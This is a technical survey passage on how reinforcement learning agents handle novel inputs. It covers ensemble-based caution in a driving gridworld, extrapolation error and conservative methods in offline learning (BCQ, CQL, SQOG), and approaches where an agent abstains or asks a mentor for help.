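The grid has two road lanes in the middle and a shoulder on each side. A fifth column shows the car's speed, from 0 to 3 cells per step. The driver can see two cells ahead, so at top speed the car moves one cell farther in a step than the driver can see. New obstacles appear at random as the car moves forward, with at most one at a time on each half of the grid.

At each step the agent can accelerate, brake, cruise, or change lane to the left or right. Accelerating and braking change the speed by one, but only from the next step onwards. Changing lanes moves the car one column sideways and costs it one cell of forward movement, and a stationary car can't do it. The rewards are:

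- +1 for each cell the car moves forward
- −2 for each off-road cell it crosses
- −2 times its speed for hitting an obstacle

The drive has no destination and never ends, so the agent discounts later rewards to keep the total finite. Each step's reward counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, which means a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Under these rules, a driver that waits until it sees an obstacle usually brakes too late. At speed 3, the car covers three cells before braking takes effect, but the driver can see only two cells ahead. Once an obstacle is visible in its lane, the car will hit it at full speed unless it changes lanes. At speed 1, the driver can see an obstacle two cells ahead, brake while crossing the first cell and stop just short of the obstacle. A cautious driver must therefore slow down while the road still looks clear.

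### What the training data leave open

Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained 2,000 networks on every transition that could occur in the familiar version of the gridworld. A transition consists of the picture before a step, the picture after it and the reward. The data show that driving faster on the road earns more reward, since a step earns 3 at speed 3 and 1 at speed 1. They also show that hitting obstacles off the road lowers the reward. Driving along an empty shoulder at speed 3 earns 3 − 6 = −3, and hitting an obstacle there earns −9.

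No training example includes a collision on the road, so at least two rules predict every recorded reward exactly. One gives a penalty of twice the car's speed for hitting any obstacle, while the other penalizes only collisions with obstacles on the shoulder. Because the networks trained on all the familiar transitions, a larger dataset could not have shown which rule is right.

The agent also can't find out during the test what the reward is for driving over an obstacle, because it receives no rewards there. A human driver who was unsure about an obstacle might roll over it slowly to see what happened, but the agent would learn nothing about the reward that way. It knows how the car moves and how likely obstacles are to appear on the road, so it only has to extrapolate the rewards.

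### Crossing one obstacle

The following calculation is this report's own simplification. Suppose the agent has just two reward models. The first ignores obstacles on the road, so crossing one at speed v earns v. The second carries the off-road penalty over to the road, so the same crossing earns v − 2v = −v. If the agent gives the penalty model a probability of q, the average reward is

(1 − q) · v + q · (−v) = v · (1 − 2q)

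| Speed | Model that ignores the obstacle | Model with the penalty | Average if q = 0.3 | Average if q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| 2 | +2 | −2 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| 3 | +3 | −3 | +1.2 | −0.6 |

When q is below one half, the average rises with speed, so an agent that maximises the average crosses at speed 3. It does so even at q = 0.45, where its estimates make a harmful collision almost as likely as a harmless one. An agent that plans for the worst model slows down, because that model gives −3 at speed 3 and −1 at speed 1.

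Taken literally, the worst model makes stopping the best choice, since a stationary car earns 0. But a car that never moves also gives up all the rewards of the clear road. To include these, suppose that a share ρ of the cells in the car's lane contain obstacles and that the car can't dodge them. A step at speed v covers v cells and hits ρv obstacles on average, each of which costs 2v under the penalty model. The average reward per step is then

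v − 2ρv²

If one cell in five has an obstacle, this comes to 0.6 at speed 1, 0.4 at speed 2 and −0.6 at speed 3. The agent that plans for the worst model now drives at speed 1 instead of stopping. An agent that maximises the average multiplies the penalty by q, and it still prefers speed 3 if q is below one half.

If only one cell in twenty has an obstacle, the rewards under the penalty model are 0.9, 1.6 and 2.1, so full speed is best even for an agent that is certain collisions are penalized. An agent that drives fast may therefore have recognized the danger but judged it too rare to justify slowing down.

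The car can also dodge an obstacle by changing lanes. At speed 3, this moves it two cells forward and earns 2 under either model, provided the other lane is clear. Driving straight over the obstacle earns 3 · (1 − 2q) on average, which is less than 2 when q is above one sixth. So with q between one sixth and one half, an agent that maximises the average reward would swerve around obstacles it can see but would not slow down.

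### How much of the ensemble has to expect a penalty

The actual agent has 2,000 networks instead of two models. It plans with the k-of-N method from the previous section, which draws N networks in each round and keeps the k least favourable. The experiment used N = 20 with six values of k. If each network either ignores road obstacles or applies the full penalty, the binomial distribution gives the share of networks that must apply the penalty before the agent would prefer crossing at speed 1 to crossing at speed 3.

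| Setting | Share of networks that must apply the penalty |
|---|---|
| 1-of-20 | 3% |
| 2-of-20 | 6% |
| 4-of-20 | 10% |
| 5-of-20 | 13% |
| 10-of-20 | 25% |
| 20-of-20 | 50% |

In the 1-of-20 setting, one penalty network among the 20 is enough to determine the round's reward. If 3.4% of all networks apply the penalty, about half the rounds will include at least one that does. The 20-of-20 setting averages all the networks it draws, so it has the same threshold of one half as the agent with two models.

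### How the agents drove

Mohammedalamen and colleagues ran each setting five times. At more cautious settings, the agent drove more slowly in the test, hit obstacles less often, and hit them at lower speeds. The agents that weren't cautious almost always drove at full speed, as they had in the familiar version. The researchers chart the speeds and collision frequencies but describe only their order in the text, so the results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

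This pattern fits the simplified account. If the 20-of-20 agent stays fast and the 1-of-20 agent slows down, the share of networks that apply the penalty should be between 3% and 50%. That range is wide, and the true figure also depends on how often the car can dodge. Running the 2,000 networks on pictures of road collisions and counting how many predict a loss would measure the share directly.

The lower collision frequency is harder to interpret than the lower speed. A car at speed 1 covers a third as many cells per step as a car at speed 3, so it meets about a third as many obstacles even if it never steers around any. If the researchers counted collisions per time step, as their discounting suggests, some of the improvement comes from driving a shorter distance. Counting collisions per cell travelled would show whether the cautious agents also avoided obstacles they could see.

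The comparison also leaves out agents that follow a single network, which were the main baseline in the digit tasks. Such an agent would presumably drive recklessly unless its network applied the penalty. With averaging, the agent's behavior no longer depends on which single network it follows, but if most networks ignore road obstacles, the agent will consistently drive fast.

As in the digit tasks, the researchers did not define rewards for the test, so they judged the driving by whether it looked sensible. Few people would dispute that hitting obstacles less often and more slowly is better. Whether the slower driving was worth the lost distance depends on how harmful a collision really is. For example, driving fast would have been the right choice if the obstacles were only patches of paint.

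### Caution that needs extrapolation

Extrapolation led an agent to overlook the safe option in the digit task, but in the gridworld an agent slows down only because some networks extrapolate from collisions on the shoulder to collisions on the road. Mohammedalamen and colleagues attribute the cautious behaviour to this extrapolation. If every network had learned that only shoulder obstacles matter, the worst of 20 networks would have ignored an obstacle on the road, and even the 1-of-20 agent would have driven over it at full speed.

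In the 2021 version of their paper, Mohammedalamen and colleagues warn against equating caution with robustness to epistemic uncertainty, because whether a robust policy is cautious depends critically on how the uncertainty is distributed. In the gridworld, that distribution comes from the networks' design and training.

The design allows the penalty to carry over from the shoulder to the road, but doesn't guarantee it. Each network receives the picture as four separate layers, which mark the pavement, the shoulder, the car and the obstacles, so an obstacle is represented the same way wherever it is. The first stage of the network is convolutional, as in the digit networks, so a filter that responds to a car near an obstacle on the shoulder can also respond to one on the road. The next stage, however, has separate weights for each position in the picture. Training includes no obstacles on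 the road, so how these weights affect the response to one probably varies with the network's starting values. This would explain why some networks apply the penalty and others don't.

Each network also has a separate set of final layers for each speed at the start of a step, so it could carry the penalty over at speed 1 but not at speed 3, where the penalty matters more. The simplified account assumes that each network carries the penalty over at every speed or at none.

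Representing the picture differently could have removed the agent's caution. Suppose the obstacles in the test had been stalled cars, shown in their own layer of the picture, which was empty throughout training. The familiar rewards would not have influenced the weights connected to that layer, and the weight decay used in this experiment would have pushed those weights towards zero. All 2,000 networks would then have tended to ignore stalled cars, so the agent would have found no disagreement among them to make it cautious. With this method, the designer doesn't need to tell the agent which actions are safe, but still has to represent a new danger in a way that resembles an old one.

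### A guarantee for tasks that never end

Chen and Bowling's original k-of-N method covers only tasks that stop after a fixed number of decisions. It treats the same situation at two different times as two separate decisions, which is impossible when the drive has no last step. Mohammedalamen and colleagues prove that when only the rewards are uncertain, the agent can ignore the time and base its choice on the current state alone.

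The proof uses a result from Sham Kakade's 2003 doctoral thesis. This result expresses the difference in long-run reward between two policies in terms of single decisions. At each state the better policy visits, the gain is the extra long-run reward from taking that policy's action once before returning to the other policy. The overall difference is the average of these gains multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If no single change of action would have gained much on average in any state, no other policy could have done much better overall. The agent can therefore run a separate learning rule in each state and still end up with a good policy for the whole drive.

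In plain terms, the theorem says that with enough rounds, the best policy the method produces comes as close as the designer likes to the best possible k-of-N policy. With the regret-matching rule used in the experiments, and with probability at least 1 − p, the shortfall is no more than

2U√n / ((1 − γ)√T) + 4U√(2 log(1/p) / T)

where n is the number of actions, T is the number of rounds and U is a limit on the size of any reward or penalty. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

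This bound was already too loose to be useful in the digit task, and it is looser in the gridworld. With five actions, γ = 0.99, 100 rounds and p = 0.05, it comes to about 46U. The researchers scale long-run rewards to the size of a single reward, so no two policies can differ by more than 2U. The bound would fall below 2U only after about 52,000 rounds, or more than a million networks at 20 per round. Here too, the training curves are better evidence that 100 rounds were enough.

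The theorem also defines success in terms of the agent's own reward models. If road obstacles had no effect on any network's reward estimates, driving over them at full speed would be the best k-of-N policy, and the guarantee would apply to an agent that did so.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities, so it excludes many real dangers. Mohammedalamen and colleagues introduce their work with a self-driving car that meets snow for the first time. They observe that snow changes how the road looks and also makes the tyres more likely to lose their grip. The theorem doesn't cover loss of grip, because it makes the car uncertain about where it will end up after it brakes or steers.

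Relaxing this assumption is hard because the past then becomes informative. A driver who skidded a minute ago has evidence about the road's grip, even if the view hasn't changed. The researchers think a sound method would have to consider policies that depend on the entire history of states, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the drive. When only the rewards are unknown and the driver receives none during the test, the history contains no evidence about them, so the policy needs only the present state.

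In *Cautious Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) do model uncertainty about transitions. Their agent first trains in varied environments where mistakes are harmless, such as simulators, and learns a model that captures its uncertainty about the effects of its actions and about catastrophic states. It then adapts cautiously to the environment where mistakes can cause harm. This approach requires training in varied environments, whereas the gridworld agent trained in only one.

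The method also assumes a finite number of states and stores a table with a separate set of action probabilities for each. The gridworld is small enough for this partly because the researchers limited the number of obstacles and how far the driver can see. A real car's camera almost never records exactly the same image twice, so the table would have no entry for most images.

In each round, the agent also has to calculate its policy's long-run reward under all 20 networks to find the least favourable ones. In the gridworld it can do this almost exactly, by updating every state repeatedly until no value changes by more than a millionth. Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggest using function approximation for larger problems. A fitted function would have to estimate long-run rewards for states the agent had never evaluated, so extrapolation errors could affect which networks the agent picks as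 the worst, as well as the rewards those networks predict.

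## Values of actions and states missing from a fixed dataset

The gridworld networks learned from every transition that could occur in the familiar version of the task. Most records of behaviour are much less complete, because they cover only the actions that someone took. Offline (or batch) reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed log of this kind, without letting it try actions itself. It appeals to designers because trial and error in the real world can be costly and dangerous (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020, *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*).

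### How an error travels backwards

When decisions follow one another, the agent needs a value estimate Q(s,a), the predicted total of present and later rewards after taking action a in state s. A standard way to learn it is Q-learning. Each logged step consists of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. For each step, the agent moves Q(s,a) towards the target

r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)

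where γ is the discount factor. The log supplies r and s′, but the second term is the agent's own estimate of what it can earn from s′ onwards. The maximum covers every action available in s′, including actions that nobody took there.

Suppose a delivery robot can be in three positions, A, B and C, and γ is 0.9. At A, it can hand its parcel to a person for a guaranteed reward of 2, or move to B for no reward. From B it moves to C, again for no reward. In the log, the robot unloads the parcel at C for a reward of 1. It could also throw the parcel there for a reward of 0, but the log contains no throws. The network therefore has to extrapolate the value of throwing, and it happens to estimate 5.

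| Position and action | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| C, unload | 1 | 1 |
| C, throw (not in the log) | 0 | 5 |
| B, move on | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| A, move on | 0.81 | 4.05 |
| A, hand over the parcel | 2 | 2 |

The highest estimate at C is 5, so the target at B is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the target at A is 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05. At A, a greedy robot therefore moves on instead of handing over the parcel for a reward of 2. It ends up throwing the parcel and earns nothing. The log contains both of the actions available at A, and the estimate for the safe option is correct. A check for unfamiliar inputs at A would find nothing wrong, because the wrong estimate is at C, two steps later.

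The network could equally have underestimated the value, but that error would not have affected the maximum. Choosing the highest estimate favours overestimates, as in the optimizer's curse, and Q-learning does this at every step.

An error can also feed on itself. Suppose a robot at a charging station earns 1 per step for staying there, so the true value of staying is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The network uses many of the same weights for all actions, and it always rates some unlogged action 20% above staying. If Q is the current estimate for staying, the next target is

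1 + 0.9 · 1.2 · Q = 1 + 1.08 · Q

Starting from 10, the estimate rises to 11.8, then 13.7, and passes 1,000 at the fiftieth update. If the network overestimated the unlogged action by only 10%, the estimate would settle at 100, ten times the true value. The estimate grows without limit when the ratio of the unlogged action's estimate to the logged action's is more than 1/γ. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, an overestimate of just over 1% is enough.

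An agent that learns online, by acting and observing the results, would soon correct the first of these errors. The robot would throw a parcel, receive 0 and lower its estimate, and later updates would carry the lower value back to B and A. Overestimating an unknown action can even be useful online, because it leads the agent to collect data where it has the least. An offline agent never throws the parcel during training, so it gets no data that would correct the estimate of 5, and going through the same log again only spreads the error further.

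### The experiments that named the problem

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) introduced the term "extrapolation error" in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* for unrealistic value estimates of state-action pairs missing from the dataset. They name three sources of this error. The dataset may contain nothing similar to the pair. It may contain too few examples to show how often each outcome follows an action. Training also gives most weight to the pairs that are most common in the dataset, which may not be the ones that the new agent's choices would produce.

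Their main test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and a learning method called DDPG. DDPG trains two networks. One estimates values, and the other learns to output the action that the first rates highest. Since the robot's actions are continuous quantities, no log can cover them all, and the second network is in effect searching for the highest estimate anywhere in the range. The researchers trained DDPG agents on three kinds of log, without letting them interact with the simulator:

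- *Final buffer*: all 1 million steps from the training of an earlier agent, with heavy random noise added to its actions for variety
- *Concurrent*: the growing log of another DDPG agent, which trained on the same data at the same time
- *Imitation*: 1 million steps recorded from a fully trained expert

They repeated each test with five random seeds and measured performance every 5,000 steps, averaging over ten episodes. They report the returns only as graphs. In each task, the offline agent did significantly worse than the agent that produced its data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged.

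The concurrent test is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data. The offline agent still did worse in every trial. The other agent's only advantage was that its own choices produced the data. If it overrated an action, it would try that action, and the disappointing result would go into the log. The offline agent overrated different actions, and the log rarely included the results of trying them.

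Expert data didn't help either. In the imitation test, the agent quickly drifted towards actions the expert never took, and it failed to learn. An expert's log contains few bad actions, so the agent has little evidence that they are bad. In a separate test, DDPG learned two much simpler tasks from only 5,000 steps of random behaviour, which covered most of what could happen. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that coverage matters more than the skill of whoever made the log.

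### Choosing only actions near the data

The first remedy of Fujimoto and colleagues restricts the maximum to actions the log contains for that state. For the delivery robot, this leaves only unloading at C. The estimates become 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and the robot hands over its parcel at A.

The restriction has to apply when the agent acts, as well as when it learns. Fujimoto and colleagues show this with a task that has two states and two actions. The only reward is 1 for taking action 1 in state 0, which leads to state 1. The best policy alternates between action 1 in state 0 and action 0 in state 1, and the log contains only these two optimal steps, once each. A kernel method, which averages over logged examples of the same action, learns their correct values, which are 5.26 for action 1 and 4.74 for action 0 when γ = 0.9. But because the log has only one example of each action, the method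 assigns these values to the actions in both states. In state 1, the agent therefore prefers action 1, which the log does not contain for that state, and stays there earning nothing.

With the restriction in both places, Q-learning provably finds the best policy that uses only logged steps. From any state in the log, that policy does at least as well as the one that produced the log. The proof assumes that an action always has the same result in a given state, and that the log includes a step starting from every state it reaches, except where the episode ends. If chance affects the results, eliminating the error may require infinite data.

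In a task like Hopper, the log almost never contains the same state twice, so the agent can't look up which actions someone took there. The practical version, BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning), instead proceeds in four steps:

1. A generative model, trained to imitate the log, proposes ten actions for the current state.
2. A second network adjusts each action slightly, within a limit Φ, to raise its estimated value.
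3. A value network scores the adjusted actions.
4. The agent takes the one with the highest score.

If the model proposed a single action and Φ were zero, the agent would imitate the log. With unlimited proposals and adjustments, BCQ would become ordinary Q-learning. To compute its targets, BCQ uses two value networks and gives three quarters of the weight to the lower estimate. If the networks estimate an action's value at 4 and 8, the combined value is 5, so the action ranks below one that both estimate at 5.5. This discourages the agent from heading for states where the two estimates differ.

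BCQ matched or outperformed the policy that generated the data in every test, including one on a fourth log of 100,000 steps in which an expert acted at random 30% of the time and with added noise otherwise. Plain imitation beat BCQ only on the pure expert data. On that data, BCQ performed worse as Φ increased, as one would expect if the adjustments led the agent to overrated actions. Slightly different settings sometimes made BCQ's values unstable on another simulated robot.

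The same researchers also tried ensembles of four and ten value networks, and trained the agent to choose actions whose values the networks agreed on. This steadied the value estimates but didn't keep the agent to the expert's actions, even though the larger ensemble measured uncertainty better. The result is weaker than one might expect from the digit task, but the digit experiments used 2,000 networks.

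If the log contains no case of a safe option such as asking for help, BCQ's generative model is unlikely to propose it, so BCQ is unlikely to choose it. In a state unlike any in the log, the model also has to extrapolate when it proposes actions, so restricting the choice to those actions no longer guarantees much.

### Lowering the values of unseen actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method of Kumar and colleagues, leaves all actions available and lowers the estimates that lack support in the data. It trains the network to minimise the usual squared error plus a penalty:

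α · [average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the logged actions]

Both averages are over logged states. The first lowers the values of actions the agent would choose, and the second raises the values of actions in the log. For actions in both groups, the two effects partly cancel. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty.

When the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state and action, setting the derivative to zero gives the effect of one update:

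Q(s,a) = target − α · [π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1]

where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent's policy takes the action and β(a|s) is the action's share of the log in that state. Suppose one action makes up 90% of the log and another 10%, the policy would choose them equally often, and α is 0.1. The estimate for the common action rises by 0.04 and that for the rare one falls by 0.4. The policy's average value falls by about 0.18.

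Kumar and colleagues prove that, if α is large enough, the policy's estimated value in any logged state is no higher than its true value. The guarantee covers the average over the policy's actions, so the estimate for a single action can still be too high. They chose this weaker guarantee because a penalty that kept every estimate below its true value would be more pessimistic than necessary. The required α shrinks as the log grows. The basic proof assumes that the log contains every action for every logged state, so it doesn't cover the delivery robot's throw, although the researchers extend the result to neural networks.

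In one practical version, the penalty falls mostly on the action with the highest estimate, with weights proportional to e^Q. For the robot at C, where the estimates are 5 for throwing and 1 for unloading, throwing gets 98% of the downward push, which reduces its overestimate. But throwing still gets 27% of the push when its estimate reaches the true value of 0, and because the log contains no throws, there is no squared error to counteract it.

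Kumar and colleagues report that CQL often achieved two to five times the return of earlier methods, especially on logs that mixed several kinds of behaviour. On some logs of human behaviour, only CQL did better than plain imitation.

The penalty depends on how rare an action is, which has little to do with how dangerous it is. If people asked for help in 1% of the logged cases and the agent's policy would ask half the time, the formula lowers the estimate for asking by 49α, or 4.9 in the example above. A safe option that people seldom needed may therefore get a lower estimate than a risky one they took often.

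CQL also applies its penalty only in states from the log. This is enough during training, because Q-learning never uses the value of a state outside the log. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may still meet unfamiliar states after deployment.

### The case for extrapolating nearby

Reductions in value spread back to earlier steps, as errors do. With γ = 0.99, a reduction of 0.18 at every step makes a policy's estimated value about 18 too low. Excessive pessimism can make an agent reject a good action merely because the log contains a slightly different one. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this pessimism by using several consecutive logged steps in each update, which brings the estimates closer to the value of the behaviour in the log. They report consistent gains over methods that use one step at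 a time.

Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and Its Neighborhood*, argue that many methods are too conservative about all unseen actions, even though the values of those near the data could be estimated fairly accurately. They treat each state-action pair as a point and take the convex hull of the logged points, which contains every weighted average of those points. In two dimensions, the hull is the shape enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them. The neighbourhood adds all points within a distance r of the hull, where r is at most the hull's diameter.

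Their first proposition limits how much a network's estimate can differ between a point x and the nearest logged point x₍₁₎, at distance d:

|Q(x) − Q(x₍₁₎)| ≤ C · (√m · √d + 2d)

Here m is the length of x or of x₍₁₎, whichever is smaller, and C is a constant. The proof holds in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealisation in which the network is extremely wide and its weights barely move during training. If C and m are both 1, the limit is 0.12 at a distance of 0.01, 1 at a distance of 0.25 and 3 at a distance of 1. The same formula applies inside and outside the boundary, but inside it d can't exceed a fixed amount, so the estimates there can't grow indefinitely.

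This limits how much the network's estimates can differ from one another, but doesn't establish that they are close to the true values. For that, Yao and colleagues use another proposition. If the estimate for the logged neighbour is within ε/2 of the neighbour's true value, and the true values of the two actions are within ε/2 of each other, then the neighbour's estimate is within ε of the unseen action's true value. The second condition is the similarity premise again. They derive it from the continuity of the network, but a continuous network can be fitted to true values that are discontinuous.

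An action can lie inside the convex hull of the logged actions and still be unsafe. Suppose the drivers in a log swerve hard left or hard right around an obstacle. Driving straight ahead is halfway between the two, so it lies inside the hull, but it leads to a crash. The proposition doesn't apply here, because neither swerve is a close neighbour of driving straight.

The practical algorithm, SQOG, stays closer to the data than the boundary requires. It adds a small amount of noise to a logged action and trains the network to give the altered action the same value as the original. This reduces both overestimation and underestimation. SQOG is less conservative than earlier methods, but it still includes a term that draws the agent's choices towards logged actions.

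To check the estimates, the researchers balanced a simulated double pendulum, where each action is a single number between −1 and 1. They took the two most common states in a log of 1 million steps and measured the true value of each action by running the simulation. In both states, the best actions were in a range that the log hardly covered. In that range, SQOG's estimates were usually close to the true values, while the estimates from TD3+BC, a simple method that keeps the agent close to the log, were not. Two states are a small sample, although the researchers also give evidence from larger tasks.

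They also tested SQOG on D4RL, a standard collection of logs for offline learning. The table gives training times and average scores on twelve logs from three simulated robots. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert.

| Method | Average score | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 36.5 | 0.3 |
| TD3+BC | 58.2 | 0.4 |
| CQL | 61.8 | 10.8 |
| MCQ, a milder form of pessimism | 68.4 | 8.0 |
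| SQOG | 70.7 | 0.4 |

The twelve scores listed for CQL actually average 59.1. SQOG had the highest score on eight of the twelve logs. Its lead over MCQ was small, and on one log of random behaviour it scored 15.6 to MCQ's 31.0. The researchers took the other methods' scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning those methods. The gap was much larger on a set of maze tasks, where SQOG averaged 124.7, MCQ 102.2 and CQL 19.6.

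These results are good evidence that blanket pessimism wastes useful information when the agent works in the environment where the data was logged. They are weaker evidence about novel inputs, because the robots and the simulation's rules stayed the same. Yao and colleagues describe actions far outside the boundary as an open problem.

### Familiar objects in new combinations

An agent can also meet a state in which every object is familiar but the combination is new. Duan, He and colleagues studied this in *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025), using a simulated car at a roundabout. The four other vehicles were either all cars or all bicycles during training, but a mixture in the test. Cars and bicycles differ in size, top speed and acceleration, so a driver in mixed traffic has to anticipate both kinds of behaviour at once.

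CQL gave the mixed traffic about the same values as familiar traffic, which Duan and colleagues take as a sign of memorising. They plot the estimates against the rewards the car later collected in successful and failed runs, and conclude that the estimates are unreliable, though they don't quantify the difference. If the estimates stay at the familiar level, the agent can't use them to identify the runs that will fail.

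CQL's penalty lowers the values of unseen actions in logged states. It doesn't prevent this error, because here the state itself is new. A longer log wouldn't help either, because the training traffic never produces a mixture, no matter how the car drives.

The convex hull is a poor guide to such states. Suppose four numbers describe the traffic, with 1 for a car and 0 for a bicycle. The log contains only all-car traffic, (1,1,1,1), and all-bicycle traffic, (0,0,0,0), so the hull is the line between them. A mixture such as (1,1,0,0) is off the line, at a distance of 1. The hull's diameter is 2, so the definition would allow a neighbourhood large enough to include the mixture. The two logged states are equally far from the mixture, and copying the value of either would give an estimate that looks familiar. In practice, SQOG doesn't copy values to new states this way, because it alters only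 the actions.

Duan and colleagues propose a diffusion model, which turns random noise step by step into a plausible sequence of states and actions. They trained it to imitate successful drives and gave it the types of vehicle present as input. The table shows the model's results in mixed traffic, averaged over three runs. PPO learns online, in this case from all-car and all-bicycle traffic.

| Method | Crashes | Average reward |
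|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 37.7 | 7.50 |
| Plain imitation, larger network | 37.3 | 7.71 |
| PPO | 36.0 | 8.19 |
| Diffusion model | 20.0 | 8.81 |

The paper attributes the failures of traditional methods to unreliable value estimates, but plain imitation uses none and crashed about as often as PPO, so they can't be the whole explanation. The ability to represent a new combination also seems to matter, and the larger imitation network shows that size alone doesn't provide it. The diffusion model still crashed 20 times, and it has no way to recognise that a combination is new and slow down in response. According to the paper, it also has difficulty with kinds of object it has never seen.

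### Starting new states at the average

If extrapolation is unreliable in a new state, the agent could ignore the state's features and start each action at a neutral value. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, use the action's average value over all the states the agent knows, counting each state once however often the agent has visited it. When the agent arrives in an unknown state, it takes the action with the highest average.

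Whether this is cautious depends on the alternatives. Suppose the known states have values of 10, 6 and 2, so a new state starts at 6. An agent offered a certain reward of 8 will take it and avoid the new state. The estimate of 6 is more cautious than that of a network that extrapolates from the best known state and predicts 10. But if the certain reward is only 4, the agent will choose the new state, regardless of what is there.

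An agent choosing an action in the new state has the same weakness as a network whose predictions return to a constant. If accelerating has been worth 6 on average and braking 4, the agent accelerates. Such averages are more likely when the log comes from a competent driver.

Zhu and colleagues chose the average as a neutral starting point, because the agent knows nothing about a state it has just discovered. Their agent learns online, and its method needs starting values at least as high as the true ones, so that it doesn't wrongly dismiss a state it has barely explored. They therefore assume that, with high probability, no unknown state is worth more than the average known one, which they call the homeland condition. Under this assumption, they prove that the agent's average loss per episode shrinks towards zero as the number of episodes grows. The agent returns to the same starting state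 after each episode, so no mistake can trap it permanently.

In offline learning, the homeland condition has the opposite effect. If unknown states are worth no more than the average, starting them at the average values them at or above their true worth, and the agent gets no new rewards to correct this. In the example with a certain reward of 4, suppose the new state is really worth 1. An online agent gets 3 less than the certain reward on its first visit and soon learns to stay away, while an offline agent gets 3 less every time it has the choice. Zhu and colleagues warn that multiplying the average by anything less than 1 could invalidate their guarantee, but an offline agent has no use for that guarantee. Starting new states at half the average, or 3, would have led it to take the certain 4.

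## Asking for help when no similar example exists

An agent that knows nothing about a new state can ask someone else to decide what to do instead of assigning the state a value. An extrapolated reward then can't make a risky action look better than the safe option, but the agent has to recognise which inputs it should ask about.

### Saying "I don't know"

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, set out a form of learning in which the learner may decline to predict. It starts with a set of candidate functions that includes the true one. An adversary picks inputs one at a time, and for each the learner either predicts the output or says "I don't know", in which case it observes the output, possibly with noise. It has to meet two conditions:

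- With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction it makes is within ε of the true output.
- It says "I don't know" at most B times, where B depends on ε, δ and the set of candidates but not on the length of the run.

In their example, an agent repeatedly takes one of three paths to the same destination and tries to find the one with the lowest cost. Each stretch of path has three features, written as 0s and 1s, and its cost is a weighted sum of them. The agent doesn't know the true weights, which are 1, 2 and 0. It first takes the middle path, which costs 13, and learns that a stretch with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1.

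A standard regression could fit these costs with weights of 1, 1 and 1. It would then estimate a cost of 14 for each of the other two paths, so the agent would take the middle path forever, even though the top one costs only 12.

A "knows what it knows" learner predicts a cost only when every set of weights that fits the record gives the same cost. The bottom path includes a stretch with features (0, 1, 1). Subtracting one known stretch from the other gives its cost as 3 − 1 = 2, so the bottom path costs exactly 14. The top path has stretches with features (0, 0, 1), which no combination of the known stretches can produce, so the learner outputs "I don't know". Both kinds of stretch are new, but the learner declines only where candidate functions that fit the record disagree. An ensemble works similarly but contains only a sample of the functions that fit.

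Never guessing wrong can require many questions. In another example from Li and colleagues, a bar owner wants to predict fights. One of the n patrons starts fights and another prevents them, but the owner doesn't know who they are. Memorising the result for every possible group of patrons could take 2ⁿ questions, or 1,024 for ten patrons. Ruling out possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker takes fewer than n(n − 1) questions, which is fewer than 90 for ten patrons. Random outcomes also increase the number of questions. To estimate a coin's probability of heads to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, the learner must say "I don't know" about 185 times.

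The bar owner can ask fewer questions because the answer is known to be one of 90 pairs, but the designer of an image recogniser has no such list. A set of functions flexible enough to include the true rewards for boots and letters would probably also include others that fit every stored digit but assign different rewards to any new image, even a clear 7. The learner would then decline to make almost any prediction.

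The definition also doesn't specify what an agent should do after it answers "I don't know". Li and colleagues had exploration in mind. In their path example, the agent first assumes the unknown stretches have zero cost, tries the top path and discovers that it has the lowest cost. For a choice between two actions, they suggest taking the one with the higher reward if both rewards are known, and otherwise taking one whose reward is unknown. An agent that followed this advice and knew only the reward for asking for help would choose a digit when shown a picture of a boot.

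A designer could make the agent ask for help instead, but would then have to choose the safe response in advance. Mohammedalamen and colleagues object to distance cutoffs because what is safe differs from task to task, and the same objection applies here. It is weaker when a competent person is available to ask, because the designer then has to specify only one response and the person can work out what is safe in that case.

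### A mentor for mistakes that can't be undone

An agent can safely try an unknown path if the worst result is an expensive trip. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) studies mistakes that the agent can't undo. In its simplest example, one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. An agent that can learn only by trying them finds out too late which is which. The paper therefore gives the agent a mentor, such as a doctor supervising a robot surgeon, who shows when asked what they would do in the current state.

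Their work builds on a model from Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In this model, the payoff of each step is the probability of getting through it without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. These probabilities multiply, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. The goal is for both its total risk beyond the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks for help to shrink towards zero as runs get longer.

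To ask less often, the agent has to reuse old answers. Both papers assume that it can do so fairly safely in similar states. Write μ(s,a) for the payoff of action a in state s, and m(s) for the mentor's action there. For some constant L and every pair of states s and s′,

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

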